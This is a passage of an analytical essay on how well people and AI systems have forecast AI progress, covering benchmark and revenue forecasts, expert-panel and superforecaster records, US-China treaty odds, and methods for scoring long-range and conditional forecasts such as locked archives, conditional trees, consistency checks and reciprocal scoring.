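Todd's scorecard has the same bias that affects deadline questions. Record scores and revenues mostly rise, so in October 2026 they can already show that a forecast for December was too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until December is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may well turn out to be too high, but it doesn't count as a miss yet. The bias is stronger for 2030 forecasts, because those that were too slow are already failing, while it will take another four years to confirm which were too fast. This doesn't change the size of the FrontierMath miss, but it does mean that a count of slow and fast misses taken partway through the period will lean towards slow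 ones.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath scores illustrate the second mistake. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025, a 34-fold increase in the odds of solving a problem. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have been 91% nine months later, close to the actual 94%. Adding percentage points at the old rate gives 70%. Extrapolating the odds only works from the right starting point, though. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024, and a forecaster who started from that score would have predicted only 55%.

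### A survey with a fixed date

A fairer test sets one date for every question and scores them all together. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, did this with a survey that asked about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

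| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
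| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, but too high on software repairs. Their median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, made a year ahead, is remarkable because Todd later forecast only 32% for a date twelve months after their target date. The speed of AI progress in 2025 could therefore be foreseen, though it helped that about two-thirds of the respondents answered after o3's results were out.

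Survey respondents were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about accuracy.

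People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, who hold some of the more dramatic views about AI, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. These are good results, but the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names. As in the 2022 tournament, one year's scores did little to show who is right about the next ten years.

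### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people questions about AI every month, should eventually provide a much better record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, and the Institute also surveys members of the public and 60 superforecasters. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of American electricity, assist with 18% of working hours and be a daily companion to 15% of adults.

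In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The difference in problems solved was small, since GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 and the forecast for 2026 implied about two.

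In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best model at the time could manage an hour and a half. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037, although eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from METR's result.

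The panel also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Institute published these forecasts in February 2026 and announced in July that AI had matched the superforecasters. Because AI has only matched them, none of the forecasts has been proven wrong yet, but the dates look too late. Several superforecasters had written that an early win would mean little, because with new entries every two weeks, one would eventually beat their score by luck.

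The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Because of the remaining 20%, the experts' overall chance does not reach 50% until roughly 2057. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports medians from two older surveys of AI researchers: 2061 in one published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether the change came from evidence or from an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The surveys define AGI differently, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

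The panel is slowly revising its views upwards. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most probably rank alongside electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. The share rose more among superforecasters, from a lower starting point.

### The Millennium Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Forecasting when AI would solve another became popular. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054, according to Todd, who himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for an AI system working independently. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026, top human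 and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the day after the announcement and confirmed every step.

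The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* helps explain how the superforecasters got this wrong. It interviews Dan Mayland, who had answered the panel's version of the question in 2025. He reasoned that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average and only one had been solved. That is one solution in 700 problem-years, so the chance of a solution to one of the six open problems was about 0.9% a year, or 0.4% for the second half of 2026. The 5% forecast was more than ten times this base rate but still far too low.

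Mayland looked beyond the base rate. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland focused largely on how seriously to take this claim and gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the median of both the experts and the superforecasters. Hassabis was about right on the date, but another company was the first to solve one.

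Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, and that forecast will probably score very well. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute recognises the solution, and the Institute waits at least two years after publication. A proof from late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the question will resolve No for 2027 and Mayland will get a Brier score of 0.0004, even though the proof came a year earlier. Even the panel's 20% for 2030 may score well, since the Institute took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution. These forecasters read the resolution rules correctly, which is often enough to score well on short questions, so anyone who judges them by their scores alone will overestimate how well they predicted the future.

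### Why the forecasts were too slow

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there year after year. One possible cause is the habit of expecting little change, which Sempere thinks forecasters learn from questions that resolve quickly. This habit could explain why superforecasters trailed experts in 2022, when they gave the AI outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did. But the same superforecasters expected too much change in hydrogen and carbon capture, and the habit can't explain an error that nearly everyone made. Members of the public, who never trained on tournament questions, expected AI progress to be at least as slow, and so did the AI researchers who said 2054. The habit also doesn't seem permanent, since by 2026 the superforecasters on the panel expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts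 did.

Base rates are a better explanation. A century of failed attempts on the Riemann hypothesis was good evidence about human mathematicians but poor evidence about AI. On benchmarks, where forecasters could follow a trend instead of a base rate, the AI Digest respondents did well. Epoch AI attributes their one large benchmark miss, on Cybench, partly to people who didn't extrapolate the trend. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that simply continued current trends was also hard to beat. So AI forecasters can do quite well on quantities that have been growing steadily, but they have little to extrapolate from when predicting firsts, such as AI solving a Millennium Problem.

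Luck may account for part of the record. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen. But they were far from independent, because better language models raised every score. If one cause had produced all four, the chance could have been as high as 1 in 43 (2.3%). Treating each year as a single outcome is safer. If forecasts were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, four slow years in a row would happen by chance one time in sixteen. That is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against the forecasters than a list of twenty failed forecasts would seem to be.

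Some of the experts Alexander spoke to deny that there is a problem. The evidence for their view is stronger than the list of failures suggests. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers about right overall. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Forecasts of AI progress also look too slow partly because they are scored before the overly fast ones can be proven wrong.

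However, Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money, in which forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Metaculus forecasts about AI beat chance but were less accurate than the site's forecasts in general. The errors on mathematics are also too large to be explained by when the forecasts were scored. The pattern to explain is a tendency to underestimate what AI can do and how much it earns, rather than a general failure to forecast AI.

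That tendency also appears in short-range forecasts, so a long horizon doesn't explain it. The panel's forecast for December 2026 was nearly out of date before the survey closed, and the 5% forecast failed within months. In the 2022 tournament, the same people underestimated AI and overestimated hydrogen when forecasting about two years ahead. Some forecasts of nuclear proliferation, by contrast, held up for 25 years. These failures show that a high score on questions about elections and share prices is a poor guide to the accuracy of AI forecasts at any horizon. They don't show that skill on short-range questions fades at longer horizons, because the forecasters lacked that skill on short-range questions about AI too.

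### The treaty forecasts

FutureSearch and Preseen gave a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI a 1% and 2.2% chance, respectively. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander discounts these forecasts, arguing that AI experts, including safety advocates like his allies, have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

The record supports him on capabilities, but a treaty depends on governments. The closest thing to politics in the scored forecasts is the AI Digest question about public concern. A crowd that largely shared his worries expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, but it rose by about 0.2. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who are right about AI's abilities may still overestimate the reaction to them.

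The capability misses could matter indirectly, since governments might agree to a treaty if AI began to frighten them. Suppose a system gives a 10% chance to progress that fast, and thinks a treaty has a 10% chance in that case and 0.5% otherwise. Its forecast should be

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.45%

If the real chance of such progress is 50%, the treaty forecast should be 5.25%. Correcting for a serious underestimate of AI progress makes the treaty more than three times as likely, but it remains unlikely. To get to 30%, Alexander would need to believe that a treaty is likely once governments are frightened, and the record of AI forecasts provides no evidence about that.

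The exact figures are less reliable than their general size. Alexander's post gives no deadline for the treaty, and a 1% chance within two years, at a steady rate, would be about 7% within fifteen. If the two systems push their forecasts away from 50% as strongly as Bridgewater's does, their answers before this correction were about 7% and 10%. Nobody has checked that such a correction suits questions like this one. The closeness of the two answers is only mildly reassuring, because the systems also nearly agreed about the common cold, at 7% and 8.8%, and they may well use the same kinds of language model and make the same mistakes.

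A strategist also needs to know how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty. Raising it from 1% to 3% might be worth a great deal of money, but raising it from 1% to 1.01% probably would not. Estimating the difference takes two conditional forecasts, one with the campaign and one without. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted a year later thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters.

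So a strategist has fair reason to believe the treaty is unlikely, but little reason to prefer an estimate of 1% to one of 5%. If a plan makes sense only when the chance is as high as 30%, its supporters should say what they know about the US and Chinese governments that the two systems missed, rather than point to the systems' poor record on mathematics problems.

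## Scoring multi-year forecasts with outcomes that arrive early

Evaluators cannot score the 1% and 2.2% treaty forecasts because the forecasts have no deadline. Even with a ten-year deadline, a No would not resolve until the end of 2036. Evaluators can get some of the evidence sooner by collecting forecasts for several dates at once, or by asking about earlier events that would change the chance of a treaty.

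### Locked archives

In a locked archive, AI systems and people answer the same questions on the same day, and nobody can change an answer later. For each event, they state the probability that it will happen within one, two, three, five and ten years. The evaluator stores each AI system's answers with the exact model version, its instructions and the web pages it read. As each date passes, the evaluator scores all the forecasts for that date. ForecastBench already stores forecasts at fixed horizons for data series, but strategists would need an archive that covers events such as treaties.

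The dates in between help separate forecasters who agree about the first year. In the earlier example, one forecaster expected the yearly chance of a treaty to stay at 2%, and the other expected it to double every year. The table assumes that the doubling forecast is right and that the yearly chance stops rising at 32%. Its last column gives the number of independent questions an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two forecasters.

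| Horizon | Steady 2% | Doubling | Expected cost of the steady forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 2% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 2 years | 4% | 6% | 0.0004 | about 3,600 |
| 3 years | 6% | 13% | 0.006 | about 500 |
| 5 years | 10% | 51% | 0.17 | about 37 |
| 10 years | 18% | 93% | 0.56 | a handful |

Few archives will contain 500 independent questions about risks that grow like this, but 40 seems possible. Evaluators could then use an archive opened in January 2027 to distinguish the two forecasters in 2032, five years before the ten-year forecasts resolve.

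Even if the governments sign a treaty in 2028, the evaluator should wait until 2037 to score the ten-year forecast. This avoids the usual bias from deadline questions that resolve early.

A treaty in 2028 would also settle the two-, three-, five- and ten-year forecasts together, so counting them as four separate results would overstate the evidence. She can avoid this by scoring each period on the forecast chance of a treaty in that period if there was none before it. A forecaster who says 4% by the second year and 6% by the third gives the third year a chance of 0.02/0.96, or about 2%. With the log score, the scores for the periods add up to the score for the whole timetable, so the same treaty isn't counted more than once.

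The closest thing to such an archive is AIRO, a dashboard of disaster forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced in September. Four named models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, give probabilities at horizons from six months to 2100. Each model submits its forecasts weekly, with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

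AIRO's main questions will be hard to score. On 10 September, the models' median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. A steady 0.01% a year would come to only about 0.04% by the end of 2030, so the forecasts imply that the annual risk will rise steeply, and the first year's outcome can't test that. AIRO's forecasts of AI capabilities can be scored sooner. For 10 March 2027, the models' median forecast of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 176.

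AIRO also shows why human forecasters should answer on the same day as the models. The Institute compares the models' 6% for 2050 with 2% from its expert panel, but the panel answered a similar question in May and June. The gap could come from differences in judgement or wording, or from news over the summer. If people and models answered identical questions on the same day, judgement would be the most likely explanation for a gap. This would also avoid the ageing human baseline that Good Judgment criticises in ForecastBench. The archive should record whether the human forecasters used AI, since many now do.

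### When the model is obsolete

A system that enters an archive in January 2027 will get its ten-year score in 2037, too late to help anyone decide whether to trust it. The score will provide little direct evidence about the systems of 2037, and nobody will be able to question the model about its mistakes if the company has withdrawn it. The stored sources can help a little in explaining those mistakes. For example, if the system gave a low probability to a treaty that was then signed, a reader can check whether it missed the relevant documents or misjudged them.

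The record remains useful because old systems are as good as new ones for testing the transfer claim, which is about whether rankings change with the horizon. Suppose thirty systems, from weak to strong, enter in 2027. In 2030 the evaluator can compare their one-year ranking with their three-year ranking, and in 2032 with their five-year ranking. If the early leaders still lead at five years, and the same holds for the 2028 and 2029 entrants, a good one-year score is a reason to trust a new system's five-year forecasts. That reason would be weaker if new systems earned their one-year scores in a different way, such as through much faster access to news.

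A low correlation between the one-year and five-year rankings would be harder to interpret, because luck affects both. An evaluator can measure the effect of luck by ranking the systems on two separate sets of one-year questions, then doing the same with five-year questions. If the two rankings at each horizon have a correlation of only 0.5, the one-year and five-year rankings would have an expected correlation of about 0.5 even if both measured the same skill. An evaluator who skipped this check might wrongly conclude that only half of the skill at one-year questions carries over to five-year questions.

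### Conditional trees

Milestones are events that arrive early and change the odds of a later outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for milestones that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events, typically for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how the probability changes if an event happens.

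The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick judgements to help choose a shorter list. The same superforecasters then spent about twenty minutes on each question on that list.

To measure a milestone's value, a forecaster needs the chance of the milestone and the chance of the outcome with and without it. Suppose the chance of a treaty by 2035 is 10%, and the milestone is formal talks opening in 2027, which has a 20% chance. The chance of a treaty rises to 30% if talks open and falls to 5% if they don't. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

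So the forecast will move up by 20 percentage points or down by 5, and the expected squared shift is

0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010

The variance of the outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is also the expected Brier score of someone who says 10%. Someone who waits until 2027 and then updates correctly on the milestone can expect a score of 0.08, so the milestone removes about a ninth of the uncertainty.

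McCaslin and colleagues use the log score instead of squared errors. They calculate how much a forecaster expects her log score on the final outcome to improve once she knows whether the milestone happened, and divide that by the improvement she would expect from learning the outcome itself. In the treaty example, this is 0.044 / 0.325, or 13.6%. The log score gives slightly more weight than squared errors do to the rare case in which talks open and the forecast triples.

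Real milestones did worse than this invented one. The best milestone for 2030 was AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. On the superforecasters' own numbers, learning whether this had happened would, on average, settle 3.55% of their uncertainty about extinction. The best milestone overall, AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, would settle 6.34%.

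These figures are still far above those of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, the best of which would settle 0.28%. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The comparison favors the interview questions, since people pick popular questions because they find them interesting, not as signs of extinction. It also rests on eight people, all of whom put the chance of extinction below 1%.

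A bigger limitation is that the measure uses the forecaster's own beliefs. It shows which events would change her mind, but she could be wrong about what those events imply.

### Good on milestones, wrong about the link

Suppose a second forecaster also gives the talks 20% and the treaty 10%, but thinks that talks hardly matter. She would give the treaty 12% if talks open and 9.5% if they don't. Her numbers are consistent too. Nobody could expect a better score than hers on the milestone or on her first forecast for 2035.

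Her mistake matters only once the milestone resolves. If talks open, she moves to 12% when she should say 30%, which worsens her expected Brier score by 0.032. An evaluator will see in 2027 that she barely moved, but can't tell this was wrong without already knowing how talks affect the chance of a treaty.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they expected to. That check would catch forecasters who don't follow their own reasoning. The second forecaster would pass it, because she would update to 12%, as she said she would.

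Accuracy on milestones can't replace accuracy on outcomes. The forecasters who did best on AI benchmarks were not especially good at predicting how the public would react to AI, and a treaty depends on that sort of link between AI progress and public reaction. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that ends in July 2100, collects public forecasts on four of the milestones, on extinction itself, and on how each milestone would change the probability of extinction.

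### Why strategy needs conditional forecasts

An estimate of how likely a treaty is if talks take place is a conditional forecast, the kind a strategist needs to judge a campaign.

Some proposals would base regulation on such forecasts. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests having AI forecasters with access to AI companies' code and research notes estimate the chance of a biological disaster if a company releases a model. A high estimate would trigger regulation before anyone had seen the danger in testing.

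The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* collected similar forecasts from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of skill, such as matching expert teams at troubleshooting virology experiments. A government would want to know whether this fivefold increase is right. But a year without such an epidemic would be little evidence for either figure, because its probability is 99.7% under the lower one and 98.5% under the higher.

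### Conditional and causal claims

A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead a planner. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a frightening AI accident happens soon. If it does, there is a 60% chance that talks open and a 50% chance of a treaty. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that talks open and no chance of a treaty. Suppose also that talks have no effect on whether there is a treaty.

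Talks then open 20% of the time. An accident causes the talks in 60% of those cases, so the chance of a treaty if talks open is 0.6 × 50% = 30%. If talks don't open, the chance that an accident has happened is only 10%, so the chance of a treaty is 0.1 × 50% = 5%. These are the same numbers as in the milestone example, but here a campaign that persuaded the governments to talk would not make a treaty more likely.

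*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses different notation for conditional and causal claims. P(Y | X), here 30%, is the chance of a treaty in futures where talks happen to open. P(Y | do(X)), here 10%, is the chance of a treaty if someone intervenes to open talks. The conditional claim is enough for a milestone, since an observer only needs to know what the news implies. Someone deciding whether to pay for a campaign needs the causal claim.

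AIRO's conditional forecasts need the same care. Each model's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose when it was conditioned on AI capabilities reaching the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast in six months. For the group, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. Slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by a similar factor, because fast progress may go together with other things that raise the models' estimates, such as fierce competition between companies.

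FutureSearch sells the two kinds of forecast separately. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advises customers to use a different function when the condition is something they control, such as how much to fund a project.

Alexander describes how to build a causal forecast from conditional ones by including the other relevant variables and changing only one of them. In the example, a forecaster would estimate the chance of a treaty for each combination of talks and accidents. After an accident, the treaty has a 50% chance with or without talks, which shows that talks have no effect. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no study of how well it works.

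It can fail if the forecaster leaves out the accident or includes too much. For example, if talks did work by producing a draft agreement, holding the draft fixed would hide their effect.

### Forecasts that never resolve

Most conditional forecasts never resolve because the condition doesn't come true. A forecast that depends on a campaign being funded can't be scored if nobody ever funds it, and a forecast of what happens if talks open has an 80% chance of being void. Leaving out void forecasts is fair, since a forecaster still gets her best expected score by reporting her real belief, but it means a test needs many more questions. If 30% is the right probability, distinguishing a forecaster who says 30% from one who says 12% takes about 160 independent cases in which talks open. Since talks open in only one case in five, the test needs about 800 questions.

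Lee and colleagues point out that causal forecasts are also hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If a treaty follows a campaign, for example, nobody can see what would have happened without the campaign. Randomised trials get around this when there are many similar cases. A causal forecast about a vaccine can therefore resolve when a trial reports its result, but nobody can randomise treaties between the United States and China.

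### How well AI systems handle conditions

Alexander gives no figures for the poor results in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 test of conditional questions, and the Institute doesn't appear to have published any. He says the systems seemed not to fully grasp the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump once the models understood it.

In November 2026, a longer paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) provided more detailed evidence. It tested 24 models on simulated worlds, which researchers can replay many times to find the true probabilities. In a strategy game, each model forecast an event, learned one fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models changed it in the right direction 86 to 94%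 of the time. But they changed it by the wrong amount, and on average their second forecasts were no more accurate than their first.

No model beat a base rate that ignored the new fact. The base rate's average squared distance from the true probability was 0.064, compared with 0.119 for the models. Much of that gap comes from the models not understanding the game, since they also lost to the base rate on ordinary questions of middling probability. Their failure to improve from the first forecast to the second is better evidence of a weakness in conditional reasoning, although the facts could have helped only a little. Someone who knew the true unconditional probabilities and ignored the facts would have been off by only 0.015.

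The models did better on a causal question. They forecast infections in a simulated epidemic if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine that cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. That forecast is easy to beat, because ignoring such a vaccine is a large mistake. Epidemics also follow equations that appear in the models' training data, and no such equations exist for the effects of a treaty.

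Lee and colleagues also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the best commercial systems may do better. For now, a strategist has some reason to trust an AI forecaster on whether an event would make a treaty more likely, but much less reason to trust it on how much more likely.

### Scoring every update

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the usual way to find top forecasters. An organiser with enough money starts with thousands of people, asks at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and picks the best 2%. This doesn't work when the questions take many years to resolve. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) proposes a scoring method meant to find skilled people sooner.

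The milestone example shows how an evaluator could save time by scoring forecasts before the outcome is known. Suppose the true chance of a treaty by 2035 is 10%, and two forecasters say 10% and 20%. Telling them apart by final outcomes takes about 220 independent questions of this kind and a wait until 2035. The evaluator could instead compare their forecasts with a well-informed probability from the end of 2027, which will be 30% or 5%. That probability has a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.09 for the outcome, so about 25 questions would be enough.

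A well-informed probability is hard to find. In practice, evaluators would use a later crowd forecast, and if the crowd misjudged the link between talks and a treaty, everyone who shared its mistake would score well. On the Millennium Problems, this method would have favoured people who agreed with a crowd that was far too slow. Evaluators can use such scores in the meantime, but have to check them against real outcomes as these arrive.

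Scoring every update against the final outcome avoids that problem, but it requires waiting for that outcome. It also measures how quickly the forecaster reacts to news, which scoring only her first forecast would not. If talks open and she stays at 10% for two years when she should say 30%, her expected Brier score is worse by 0.04 on each day of the delay. However, this method doesn't create many more tests, because a hundred updates about one treaty all share one outcome.

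Short questions already measure how quickly a system reacts to news. If an evaluator averages the daily scores over a ten-year question, half of the result comes from forecasts made with less than five years to go, and a tenth from those made in the final year. A system that forecast badly in 2027 but followed the news closely from 2032 could still outscore other systems. To measure long-range judgement, the evaluator has to report scores separately by how much time was left when the system made each forecast.

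## Testing long-range forecasters without waiting for outcomes

An archive that opens in January 2027 can't score a five-year forecast before 2032. Evaluators who want an answer sooner have to judge forecasts by something other than outcomes, such as logical consistency, other forecasters' opinions, a simulated world or the quality of the written reasoning. These substitutes give results within days or weeks, but a forecaster can do well on any of them and still be wrong about the future.

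### Consistency checks

Suppose a system gives a 20% chance of a treaty by 2030 and, when asked separately, a 15% chance of one by 2035. Any treaty signed by 2030 also counts for 2035, so the second number shouldn't be lower than the first. A bettor who could trade at these prices would sell one contract for 20 cents that pays $1 if there is a treaty by 2030, and buy another for 15 cents that pays $1 if there is one by 2035, leaving her with 5 cents at the start.

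| Outcome | Contract she sold | Contract she bought | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by 2030 | −$1 | +$1 | $0.05 |
| Treaty between 2031 and 2035 | 0 | +$1 | $1.05 |
| No treaty by the end of 2035 | 0 | 0 | $0.05 |

She makes money whatever happens, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, and we can know this without waiting until 2035.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turns this idea into a score with ten checks. One tests whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another tests whether the chance of talks, multiplied by the chance of a treaty if talks open, equals the chance of both. The score is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against a program that starts from the system's probabilities and moves its prices as she trades. A set of forecasts fails if that profit reaches 0.01,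 about what she could make from a system that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

This threshold is lenient for moderate probabilities and strict for extreme ones. The treaty forecasts of 20% and 15% allow a guaranteed profit of only about 0.004, so they would pass. Forecasts of 6% by 2030 and 1% by 2035 are also five percentage points apart, but they allow a profit of 0.022 and would fail. Even with this leeway, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the check on opposites 58% of the time on questions from forecasting platforms. It failed the check that applies to deadlines, where one event implies another, 27% of the time.

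Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, using versions of eight models on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. A positive correlation below means that more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores.

| Check | Questions from platforms | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of talks × chance of treaty if talks = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
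| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| One event implies another | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlations for the models' error rates on MMLU, the general knowledge test, were 0.55 and 0.38, and the overall correlations for consistency are not much higher. Consistency may therefore mostly show which model is more capable. The conditional check did much better, plausibly because it catches a system that answers 50% to everything. Such a system passes the checks on opposites and deadlines but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%. Still, the conditional check's result is probably inflated, because it was the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters.

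Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate when scored against real outcomes. A developer who trained a model to pass such checks might therefore make it more consistent without improving its judgement.

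A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. In the earlier treaty example, the forecasters who put the yearly chance at 2% and 10% can both pass every consistency check at every horizon. The checks can expose a forecaster who adds up risk wrongly, but they can't show which yearly rate is right.

Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and they hypothesise that the link between consistency and accuracy extends to longer horizons. Their evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few months, so relying on it for 2028 assumes that the link holds over longer periods. Evaluators could test this assumption before 2028 on models trained only on old text, though these are much weaker than current systems.

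### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with those of another skilled group instead of with the outcome. The organiser splits good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best strategy is to do the same and report what she finds.

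Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in a randomised experiment (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The errors below are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

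| How people could win | Number of people | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |

The 17 superforecasters had a median error of −0.87. The gap between the accuracy group and the reciprocal group was far from significant, but the standard errors are consistent with a true gap of about 0.15, which is most of the improvement from the accuracy prizes. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person gave, the accuracy group did significantly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 versus −0.51). The lottery group scored −0.32, so by this measure reciprocal scoring produced about two-thirds of the benefit of scoring against outcomes, which is a good result for a method that doesn't need them.

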